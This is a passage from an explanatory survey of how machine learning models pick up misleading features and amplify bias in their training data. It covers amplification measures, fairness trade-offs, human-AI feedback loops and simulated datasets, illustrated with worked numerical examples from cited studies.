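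They prove that the network learns the misleading input first, and exponentially fast. If unmatched cases are extremely rare, the network gets nearly all matched cases right and nearly all unmatched cases wrong, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the misleading input. Once the misleading input predicts the matched cases confidently, those cases produce very little loss, so training does little to move the network towards the true rule.

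With a fixed share of unmatched cases, their errors eventually stop the misleading input's weight from growing, and the true rule can catch up. For one idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time this takes. If λ (lambda) is the share of unmatched cases, the weight on the true rule grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

If the weight on the true rule starts at 0.01, it overtakes the weight on the misleading feature after about 13 units of training time when 10 per cent of cases are unmatched, 59 units when 1 per cent are, and 400 units when 0.1 per cent are. Simulated whole networks also ended up following the true rule when there were enough unmatched cases, but some neurons continued to respond to the misleading input.

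So whether a model relies on a misleading feature can depend on when training stops. But longer training may not help if the data are limited. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains on new cases at every step, while most real models train on the same cases repeatedly and can memorise the exceptions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that very large models are especially prone to memorising them. This may explain why Nam and colleagues' network eventually reduced its loss on the unmatched training images but identified only 45 per cent of new unmatched digits correctly.

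Even a fully trained linear network can give more weight to the pattern with more examples. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat each combination, such as water birds on water, as a cluster of points. In the simplest case, the final weight on the feature that identifies a cluster is

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, each of the two matched clusters holds 45 per cent of the data and each of the two unmatched clusters holds 5 per cent. If v is 0.1, the weights are 0.82 for a matched cluster and 0.33 for an unmatched one. If v is 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance therefore matters much more when the members of a cluster differ from one another, as birds and loan applicants do.

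The training method also affects how much a model relies on a misleading feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent, the basic step-by-step method, with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. On simulated data with a complex true feature and a simple misleading one, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the misleading feature. Those trained with Adam learned more of the true feature and were more accurate on test data.

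### Steady growth from mild correlations

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, found no sign of the sharp threshold that the strength condition gives. They trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from benign lesions, and added a small coloured square to the edge of every image. One colour appeared mostly on melanoma images and the other mostly on benign ones. They raised the share of images that followed this pattern from 52 to 80 per cent in four-point steps, and also ran the experiment on nine tasks with everyday photographs.

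The networks relied on the squares even when the colours were only slightly better than chance. As the share of matched images rose, performance improved on test images with the same colour scheme and worsened on those with a different one. Both changes were linear on the log-odds scale that Bissoto and colleagues used. They saw a similar pattern with features that occur naturally in skin images, such as rulers, ink marks and dark corners. That evidence is harder to interpret because the training and test images also differed between levels of bias.

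In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the misleading feature's pull is β_s(2α − 1)/2, which is above zero whenever more than half of the cases match and grows in a straight line with α. The threshold is the point on that line where the pull starts to exceed that of the true feature. Below it, the misleading feature already affects scores but doesn't yet push unmatched cases towards the wrong answer. Label bias likewise moves scores before it changes decisions. If some lesions are harder to recognise than others, different lesions also cross the threshold at different levels of bias, so the overall effect is gradual.

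A mild correlation matters more when the true feature leaves doubt. Suppose the lesion suggests a 50 per cent chance of melanoma and the square has the melanoma colour. If the square's colour matches the diagnosis in 60 per cent of training images, the best classifier for those data raises its estimate to 60 per cent, and if it matches in 80 per cent, to 80 per cent. If the lesion instead suggests a 95 per cent chance and the square has the benign colour, the estimate falls only to 93 per cent with a 60 per cent match and to 83 per cent with an 80 per cent match. The square can therefore decide doubtful cases even when the correlation is too weak to change the decision in clear ones.

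A sharp threshold is a reasonable description when cases are much alike and the true feature is reliable, as in simulations. A model's reliance on the misleading feature is more likely to grow gradually in medicine, lending or hiring, where the available information leaves many cases uncertain. Developers in these fields can't assume that a 55 per cent match is harmless just because it is far below some threshold.

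Bissoto and colleagues also found that the misleading feature hadn't stopped the networks from learning the true ones. If the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, performance hardly depended on how biased the training had been. On the everyday photographs, the slope of performance against training bias was 1.22 when the familiar colours followed a different scheme, but only 0.13 when there were no squares. A model can therefore learn to recognise the lesion and still rely on the square whenever one is present. Removing the square may then be enough, but a developer can rarely remove every trace of a feature such as scanner type.

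### What more varied data can do

More varied training data can make a misleading feature less predictive. *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?* (Zewe, 2022) describes a study in which researchers from MIT, Harvard and Fujitsu trained networks to recognise objects from different viewpoints. If every picture of a certain car shows the front, a network may not recognise the car from the side. The researchers kept the number of images constant and varied how many combinations of object and viewpoint the images covered. With more combinations, the networks got better at recognising objects from viewpoints they hadn't seen, but it became harder for them to recognise the combinations they had seen.

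Networks trained separately to recognise objects and viewpoints overcame the bias far better than networks trained on both tasks together. The researchers traced this difference to individual neurons. Separate training produced more neurons that specialised in either the object or the viewpoint, and fewer that mixed the two.

In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) found a similar trade-off in a task without images. Their models predicted which of two search algorithms would find the better solution to a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale on which solutions are scored doesn't affect how they behave if the order stays the same. But it did change the models' inputs, which gave the models a misleading feature to learn.

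A model with all the features explained 85 per cent of the variation in the results on the original problems, but only 23 per cent when Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scales. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't affect explained 45 per cent in both tests. Calculating the features from rankings instead of scores gave 66 per cent in both. Adding stretched problems to the training data also helped with new stretched problems, but lowered the explained variation on the original ones by up to 31 percentage points.

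A model that ignores a misleading feature can be expected to lose some accuracy on the original data, because the feature does help predict the outcome there. A test set from the same source as the training data can therefore make the better model look worse. On Tanaka and colleagues' original problems, the ranking-based features performed worst, although they held up best when the scales changed.

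Varied examples may also teach a model to resist misleading features it hasn't encountered before. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As the share of additional training examples with misleading correlations rose from 0 to 100 per cent, both models became more accurate on new types of misleading correlation and less accurate on ordinary examples. But each example with a misleading correlation replaced an ordinary one, so the drop in accuracy on ordinary examples may come partly from training on fewer of them.

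### What pretraining changes

Many developers start with a *pretrained* model, which has learned from a large general data set, and *fine-tune* it on a smaller set for their own task. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) cites earlier work on language models, which found that pretraining helps a model learn more from the few examples that contradict a misleading correlation. The paper itself argues that pretraining can improve performance on unfamiliar cases but can't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

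The breast MRI results fit this view. Won and colleagues' models were all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but their accuracy still fell to about 50 per cent when scanner strength was the misleading feature. The training data contained no unmatched images, so the pretrained models had no exceptions to learn from. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that pretrained models relied too much on backgrounds.

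Pretraining can also replace one misleading feature with another. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared Waterbirds models with and without pretraining on ImageNet. Adding a small yellow square to a picture made the models without pretraining 12 per cent more likely to predict a land bird, probably because many yellow birds in the training data were land birds. The same square made the pretrained models less likely to predict a land bird. But adding a human face to the background made the pretrained models up to 4 per cent more likely to predict a land bird and hardly affected the others.

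*Think Twice* (2023) found that larger question-answering models pretrained on more data tended to rely less on misleading features, though there were exceptions. It also found that a method meant to reduce this reliance sometimes increased it, while improving accuracy on most other data sets. Better accuracy on new data therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a misleading feature.

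*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that an image model was more likely to keep a misleading correlation from its pretraining when the correlation was strong, when the misleading feature stood out more than the true one, and when there were few images for fine-tuning. Changing the mix of images in the fine-tuning data corrected the bias relatively easily, with little loss of performance.

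## When does a model amplify the bias in its data, and when does it weaken it?

The most accurate possible classifier can amplify a bias even when no feature is misleading. Suppose a bank's records list 60 per cent of past applicants in group A and 40 per cent in group B as good risks, and nothing else in the files helps to predict repayment. As with the twelve identical applicants, the rule with the fewest errors follows the majority in each group, so it accepts everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the records to 100 in the decisions.

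Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more extreme case. A company has hired 51 per cent of its male applicants and 49 per cent of its female ones, and its model knows only an applicant's sex. The model's scores, 0.51 and 0.49, copy the 2-point gap exactly. But if the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no woman. Plecko and Bareinboim separate the two steps:

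gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in rounding,

where rounding is a person's decision (1 or 0) minus the person's score. It is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so the cut-off adds 98 points to the 2 that the model learned. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B are good risks, the best rule accepts everybody, and a 30-point gap disappears.

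Better information about individuals changes the result. Suppose the bank in the first example also has a credit check that is equally reliable in both groups and for good and bad risks.

| Credit check is right in | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases (useless) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 70% | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | 12 |
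| 90% | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Someone who knows only an applicant's group can predict the label correctly in 60 per cent of cases. The best rule uses only the group if the check is less reliable than that, and only the check if it is more reliable. When the rule uses the check, the gap falls below 20 points, because the check wrongly refuses more people in group A, which has more good risks, and wrongly accepts more in group B. Real files contain many clues of varying strength, so the switch between them is less abrupt. A model can rely on the clues in clear cases and on the group in doubtful ones.

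### Measuring amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure that much later work builds on. They trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men made up 33 per cent of the people cooking in the training images, but only 16 per cent of the people the model labelled as cooking. Across 212 activities, the share of the gender more common in the training images was on average 5 percentage points higher in the model's predictions, and 7 points higher for activities in which that gender made up more than 70 per cent of the training examples. But the model amplified the bias in only 46 per cent of the activities.

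Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a replacement. For each group, they calculate

P(predicted positive | group) − P(labelled positive | group).

They reverse the sign for any group whose labels are positive less often than average, then average over the groups (and over the tasks, if there are several). In the 60/40 example, group A contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and group B contributes −(0 − 0.4) = 0.4, so the amplification is 0.40. With a credit check that is right in 80 per cent of cases, the amplification is −0.04, so the model weakens the bias. With two groups and one task, the result is always half the growth in the gap.

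The older measure takes the positive cases and calculates each group's share of them, so a group can look favoured merely because it is large. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, 30 of the 90 people in one group have positive labels, compared with 20 of the 30 in another. The first group supplies most of the positives, though its members are half as likely to be positive. If a model labels everyone in the second group positive and nobody in the first, the older measure gives −0.6, as if the bias had shrunk, while the new one gives +0.33, which correctly shows that it grew. The problem also occurs in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens are men, but only because the collection contains about two and a half times as many men as women.

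With more than two groups, changes can also cancel out in the older measure. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group are positive, 10 of 50 in a second and 20 of 30 in a third. If a model labels the first group correctly, everyone in the second negative and everyone in the third positive, the first group still makes up 40 of the 70 positives, so the older measure gives zero, while the new measure gives 0.18.

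The new measure is called directional because it separates two kinds of error that the older one combines. A model might predict a keyboard because it has recognised a man, or predict a man because it has recognised a keyboard. In Zhao and colleagues' predictions for COCO, men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70 to 83 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men and too many men in pictures of keyboards, so the problem was in its gender predictions. A developer could remove that error by not predicting gender.

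The cut-off also explained most of the amplification in that data set. The model labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, although only 71.2 per cent were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two shares matched, the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which adjusted the predictions to keep each object's gender ratio close to the one in the training data, had reduced that measure only to 0.021.

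Models that differ only in the random starting point of their training can be equally accurate and still differ in amplification, so a figure from a single training run is weak evidence. Measured amplification also depends on the reference chosen. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its amplification was 0.14 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", and −0.13 relative to American employment statistics.

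A single figure for the total gap can also hide opposing effects. Plecko and Bareinboim applied their method to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in a scenario where the half of patients with the highest predicted risk get the closest monitoring. The direct effect of race lowered African-American patients' chances of this care, while factors such as age and diagnosis raised them. Choosing the top half enlarged the effects in both directions. They argue that regulators should decide separately whether to let a real difference in outcomes affect a score and whether to let a cut-off then enlarge that difference.

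### A controlled experiment on images

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, trained networks on images in which they could set the bias exactly. They used Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. They randomly assigned half the classes a positive label and the other half a negative one. To create two groups, they inverted the colours of a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive images and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20 per cent of the positives and 80 per cent of the negatives, so a network could get 80 per cent of the labels right by checking only for inversion. They trained 20 networks for each setting and used Wang and Russakovsky's measure of amplification.

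The networks didn't amplify bias when the data had none. With Fashion MNIST, they also didn't amplify the maximum bias, where the group determines the label and the gap can't grow. Between these extremes, they consistently amplified the bias, and the amplification generally increased with the bias until the bias was near its maximum. With CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a lower level of bias, and the networks weakened the maximum bias. Hall and colleagues suggest that this happened because a network can't always tell whether a CIFAR-100 photograph is inverted.

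Small and large networks amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues think that a small network relies on inversion because it can't learn much else, while a large one can learn both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. They found the same pattern when they varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore end up with more amplification than necessary.

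More training data reduced amplification once the training set had reached a certain size. Networks trained on very little data also amplified less, probably because they memorised chance patterns and never learned the bias properly.

Amplification also changed greatly during training. In 50 networks trained at ε = 0.3, it was strongest at the start, when the networks already did well on images whose group matched the label but badly on the rest. It declined as they learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end. A developer who stops training early to save money could therefore get a more biased model.

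Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so the networks had to detect inversion and the object determined the group. The networks now weakened the bias early in training, but this effect largely disappeared later. This resembles the result of Nam and colleagues' swapped tasks, in which only the feature that was easier to learn misled the network. In a last experiment, each image blended two photographs, one showing the class to predict and the other the group. When the group's photograph was faint, the networks weakened the bias. They began to amplify it as the group's photograph became more visible than the class's, and the amplification grew as that visibility increased further.

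These results fit the credit-check example, where decisions depend on whether group or individual information is the better guide. However, Hall and colleagues studied only image tasks with two labels and artificial groups. A bank can't choose how clearly its files reveal an applicant's race. To measure how clearly they do, it would have to build a model that predicts race, which it may have good reasons to avoid.

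### Weak clues and scarce data

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, study a related effect, in which a model predicts one label more often than that label occurs. Some of this excess is unavoidable. Let p be the share of positive cases, and suppose that the features are independent and follow bell curves around different averages for positives and negatives. If D is the distance between those averages, in standard deviations, the most accurate classifier exceeds the true share of positives by

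1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 75 per cent of cases are positive and D is 2, the classifier labels 79 per cent as positive. If D is 1/2, it labels 99 per cent as positive, because the features then carry so little information that the common label is nearly always the better guess. Any change that removes this excess lowers accuracy.

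Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind of amplification. A loan file might contain one strong sign of repayment, one strong sign of default and hundreds of weak signs, most of which point towards repayment. With too few training cases, gradient descent gives the weak signs too much weight, and their combined influence tips doubtful cases towards a prediction of repayment. In simulated data with equal numbers of both labels and 1,000 weak features pointing the same way, a logistic regression predicted the favoured label 24 percentage points too often. In similar simulations with more training data, the weights on the weak features shrank towards their proper size and the excess diminished.

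Removing weak features after training often helped. On a prostate cancer dataset, it cut the excess from 47 to 10 points and raised accuracy from 53 to 90 per cent. For a neural network that judged whether faces were "attractive", it cut the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2 with no loss of accuracy. On a colon cancer dataset, it made almost no difference. These figures are for each dataset as a whole. The gap between two groups would widen only if the weak features were unevenly distributed between them, which these experiments did not measure.

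### Underfitting and rare positive cases

A model that is too simple for its data can also understate how many people in a group deserve a positive decision. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, measure this with an underestimation score:

share of the group that the model accepts / share of the group with positive labels.

A score below 1 means the model accepts too few applicants. The researchers simulated 5,000 university applicants, half of them from a group with lower test scores on average, and trained seven common types of classifier. Underestimation for this group got worse when they added noise to the features and, in the four types that allowed it, when they strengthened regularisation, which penalises complicated rules. It was also worse when few applicants had been admitted overall and few of those admitted came from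 the disadvantaged group. This is probably because a weak model seldom finds enough evidence to lift an applicant's score above the cut-off when positive cases are rare.

Underestimation can double one measure of inequality and leave another unchanged. Suppose 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have positive labels, and a model accepts 24 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B. The gap is still 20 points, so Wang and Russakovsky's measure is zero. But group B's rate has fallen from a third of group A's to a sixth.

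The choice between differences and ratios may explain a disagreement about COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares ratios, and reports that a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS records amplified their racial disparity by 20.58 per cent. It infers that the commercial COMPAS model probably amplifies bias at least as much, because that model is less accurate. But Wang and Russakovsky used differences to measure amplification in the commercial model's own scores, and found almost none at nearly any cut-off. They did find a large racial gap in the share of people wrongly classed as high risk, so a model can be unfair even if it doesn't amplify bias.

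Blanzeisky and Cunningham tried to correct the underestimation by adding artificial applicants. One method copied admitted applicants from the favoured group and assigned the copies to the disadvantaged group. Another changed rejected members of the disadvantaged group to admitted. When they doubled the number of admitted applicants in the disadvantaged group, the first method produced scores from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the data. When they tuned the number of additions on the training data, both methods brought the score close to 1, though the first still overshot by about 10 per cent on real census income records.

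Rare positive cases are also a problem in automated marking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied short written answers to five questions in a California science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Human markers had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14 per cent of the answers and rarely got 2 points. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on 1 per cent of the available training answers to imitate a small data set, and repeated this ten times for each question. They measured amplification as the growth in the gap between the two groups' rates of top marks, which equals

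(false top marks: other pupils − English learners) + (missed top marks: English learners − other pupils),

with each term a share of all the group's answers. The gap grew on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, which was 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the gap in the human marks.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of high-scoring English learners in the training data, which may lead the model to treat fluent phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge. When they added 20 more real answers of this kind, amplification fell clearly on three questions, barely changed on another and rose slightly on the last, which only partly supports their explanation. Adding 20 artificial answers, which combined the content of other pupils' good answers with English learners' phrasing, reduced amplification on four of the five questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case.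 The researchers treated the human marks as correct, so their results can't show whether the markers undervalued English learners' answers.

### Model size and shared training

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse how a model's size, its regularisation and the make-up of the data interact. They compare a single model trained on both groups with separate models for each group:

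amplification ratio = error gap with the shared model / error gap with separate models.

If separate models for groups A and B have average errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the gap is 0.04. If a shared model has errors of 0.11 and 0.19, the gap is 0.08, so the ratio of the shared model's gap to the separate models' gap is 2. A ratio below 1 means sharing a model weakens the bias. This ratio compares errors, so it can differ from a measure based on how many people the model accepts.

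Their theory covers linear models, including a simplified neural network of adjustable size, and they checked its formulas against simulations. A shared model can amplify the gap even when the groups are the same size and no feature is misleading, if the groups' data differ in other ways. When there are more features than training cases, amplification peaks where the model has about as many adjustable parameters as training cases. A model of that size can only just fit all its training data, so noise affects it strongly. Each separate model trains on only half the cases, so it reaches this point at half the size. The gap between the separate models is then unusually large, and the shared model weakens the bias by comparison.

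Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. When the data had more features than cases, models with far more parameters than cases still amplified the bias. In another set-up, where some features varied only within a minority group, that group's error could peak at several model sizes, and a gap between the groups could remain however large the model became.

With strong regularisation, the ratio was about 1 in both large and small models. As the researchers relaxed it, models with more parameters than cases amplified the gap more, while models with fewer parameters than cases weakened it more. In this theory, relaxing regularisation has much the same effect as training for longer, so a large model amplifies the gap more as training goes on. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training, but the two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons.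 Hall and colleagues compared a model's predictions with the labels, while the theory compares a shared model's error gap with that of separate models. A barely trained network may base its predictions mostly on group, which makes them differ more between the groups than the labels do. But separate models are just as inaccurate at that stage, so their error gap is no smaller than the shared model's.

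Training one model on two groups can also protect a group from bad labels. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped the training labels of 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours differed noticeably in error, but a shared network was about equally good at both. The shared network could learn the digits' shapes from the red examples, which had fewer wrong labels. Unlike one-sided label bias, the errors went in both directions, so they gave the network little reason to treat green digits differently.

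### Settings applied after training

In image generators, much of the amplification can arise after training, as it does with a cut-off. Many of these systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the settings of this process can increase or reduce bias without retraining.

One such setting is guidance, which pushes each step towards the content the user requested. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested it on coloured digits, where the share of a colour in the training data ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. With guidance off, the generated shares were within about 2 percentage points of the training shares. The difference widened as guidance increased, and about two-thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest settings. The same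 model amplified bias in opposite directions when it was guided by classifiers with opposite biases. Guidance therefore added most of the amplification.

### When people learn from the model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to a neural network and back to other people. Each of 50 participants saw 100 arrays of twelve faces for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A network trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad.

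To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on other sets of labels. In this table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" exceeds 50 per cent.

| Training labels | Labels that are correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
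| Random answers with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same 3-point bias had very different effects depending on how well the faces predicted the labels. When the labels were nearly correct, the network learned to classify the faces and copied the bias. When the labels were random, the faces didn't help predict them, so the network made the fewest errors by always choosing the more common answer, as in the 60/40 example. The participants' answers were noisy and fell between these two cases. The amplification therefore came from a small bias combined with a lot of inconsistency. Records of human decisions about loans or job applicants are likely to have the same combination.

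A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. They chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network. While working with it, they did so in 56.3 per cent of their initial answers overall and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. Among another 50 people, who worked with answers from human participants instead, the rate went from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent, which was not a significant change.

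Part of the effect came from what people believed about their partner. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was a person, the rate of "more sad" answers still rose over the session, but only to 55.3 per cent. When they presented human answers as coming from an AI system, the rate rose to 54.6 per cent.

This bias towards one answer harms no social group, so Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment with 100 participants on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men, although only 44 per cent of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent of the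 time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The experiments did not establish how long the effect lasts. In a separate task, judging the direction of moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

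## Do results from simulated data hold for real data?

Many of the exact results about bias come from *simulated data*, which describes invented people and is generated from rules that the researcher wrote. Experiments need the true outcomes and the amount of bias, and real records lack both. For example, a bank's file shows that a clerk marked an applicant as a bad risk, but not whether the clerk was right. With simulated data, the researcher knows the true outcomes and the amount of bias. The researcher can also create the same people with and without the bias, train a model on each version, and attribute any difference between the models to the bias. But the result depends on the rules, which may leave out something that matters in a real bank or hospital.

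### How a simulator works

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, describe a simulator in which each kind of bias has its own dial. In simplified notation, let g be 1 for a person in group B and 0 for a person in group A. The program then calculates

income = random amount − h₁g

repayment score = a × income − b × neighbourhood − h₂g + random amount

recorded income = income − m₁g + random error

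recorded score = repayment score − m₂g + random error.

The neighbourhood is a number that tends to be lower for richer people and can also depend on the group. People repay if their repayment score exceeds a cut-off, and the records list them as repayers if their recorded score does.

The parameters h₁ and h₂ add bias to the simulated world itself, while m₁ and m₂ add it only to the recorded data. Suppose the simulator draws an income of 30,000 for someone in group B. If h₁ is 5,000, this person actually earns 25,000 and is less likely to repay. If m₁ is 5,000 instead, the person earns 30,000 and is as likely to repay as anyone else with that income, but the recorded income is 25,000. The simulator can also delete the income column, or remove members of group B so that mostly poorer ones remain.

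Baumann and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on simulated data about college admissions and loans. They compared models that had group membership as an input with models that didn't.

| Bias against group B | Model sees the group | Model doesn't see the group |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is really lower | Gap grows with the bias | Same gap |
| A feature is only recorded as lower | No added gap, slightly lower accuracy | Gap appears, accuracy falls further |
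| Repayment is really lower | Gap grows with the bias | Equal acceptance rates |
| Repayment is only recorded as lower | Gap grows with the bias | Gap disappears |

In the second row, a model that sees the group can learn that a recorded 25,000 in group B means the same as 30,000 in group A. If the group is hidden, the model can't make that correction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents separating biases in this way as a way to find out how each affects accuracy and fairness. In real records, the cases in the first two rows can look identical, since both show lower values for group B.

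The result in the last row doesn't carry over to most real data. Hiding the group removes the effect of the false labels only because nothing else in that simulation depends on the group. In the Adult data, the other columns largely reveal a person's gender, and Ceccon and colleagues' false labels widened the gap between men and women even though the models didn't use the gender column.

Even two simulations can give different results. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal true positive rates on biased records can recover the best decisions. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the same requirement failed when the labels were biased. The results differ because the two simulations mislabel different repayers. Suppose group B has ten repayers, six with strong files and four with borderline ones, and a model accepts only the six. If the clerk mislabels four repayers at random, the model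 accepts about 60 per cent of the recorded repayers, so the requirement detects the problem. But lowering everyone's recorded score by the same amount mislabels the four borderline repayers. The model then accepts all six recorded repayers and meets the requirement, although it still refuses four people who would repay. Loan officers probably make more mistakes about borderline applicants than about strong ones, so Baumann and colleagues' simulation may be more realistic for lending.

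### What more complex data changes

*Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy, 2021) offers a more complex alternative to the kind of simulated admissions data that Blanzeisky and Cunningham had used to study underestimation. One widely used dataset of that kind has three inputs: gender, SAT score and IQ. The newer datasets describe up to 37,607 mortgage applicants by 18 features, including occupation, household type, income, house value and loan length. Researchers choose the age that separates younger from older applicants, the score that counts as a good risk, and the amount of noise. In a first experiment, a logistic regression accepted younger applicants at less than 80 per cent of the rate for older ones. However, Blanzeisky and colleagues did not inject the same bias into the simple and the complex data, so they did not measure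 what the extra features change.

Extra features can reduce the effect of a bias in one feature. The mortgage data includes the ratio of repayments to income, so a model can calculate income from that ratio and the loan's size, length and interest rate. If a clerk understated young applicants' incomes but the ratio was right, the model would still have the correct information. More generally, suppose a bank has four equally reliable measures of income with independent errors, and one of them understates group B's incomes by 8,000. A linear model that isn't given the group puts at most a quarter of the weight on that measure, so it underestimates group B's incomes by at most 2,000. It is only plausible that extra features reduce bias this way in real records, because the injection experiments changed labels or deleted cases and left the features alone. The extra measures also wouldn't help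 if all four came from the same wrong figure.

Extra features can also let a bias in, because many weak clues together reveal the group. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations on every feature, and the features are independent bell curves. Together, the features then reach this proxy strength:

| Number of features | Proxy strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
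| 18 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

Real features overlap, so their combined strength grows more slowly as more are added, but the evidence for this effect is better than for the first effect. Ceccon and colleagues saw it in reverse. After they removed features from the Adult dataset, false labels widened the gap less.

A third effect of complexity concerns misleading features. Like the coloured squares on skin images, they mainly decide doubtful cases, and there are more of those when the true relationship is hard to learn. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease, and a harmless mark appears on 70 per cent of diseased patients' scans and 30 per cent of the others. The best classifier for these data diagnoses marked patients when the other signs suggest a chance above 30 per cent, and unmarked patients only above 70 per cent. If the signs of disease follow bell curves, the best classifier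 detects these shares of diseased patients:

| Accuracy from the true signs alone | Detected with the mark | Detected without it | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| 85% | 93% | 73% | 19 points |
| 70% | 91% | 39% | 52 points |

A simulation that makes the true relationship too easy can therefore make a misleading feature look harmless.

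### A test on simulated brains

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, ran an experiment with the same 70 and 30 per cent shares on much more complex data. They created 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming an average brain, using real scans of 50 people to keep the deformations realistic. A deformation in one region represented the disease, and a second deformation, unrelated to the disease, marked the group. They made three versions of the same simulated patients: one without the second deformation, one with it next to the diseased region, and one with it on the opposite side of the brain.

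Without the second deformation, a neural network classified 85 per cent of test scans correctly and detected the disease about equally often in both groups. The gap in true positive rate between the groups was 22 percentage points larger when the second deformation was near the disease, and 17 points larger when it was far away. The simple calculation gives 19 points at that level of accuracy, so in this case it predicted the behaviour of a large network on millions of image points fairly well.

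The calculation doesn't include the mark's location, so it can't explain the difference between 22 and 17. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the deformation less when it was further from the disease. The results varied by about three points between training runs, so this difference needs confirmation, preferably with other kinds of network.

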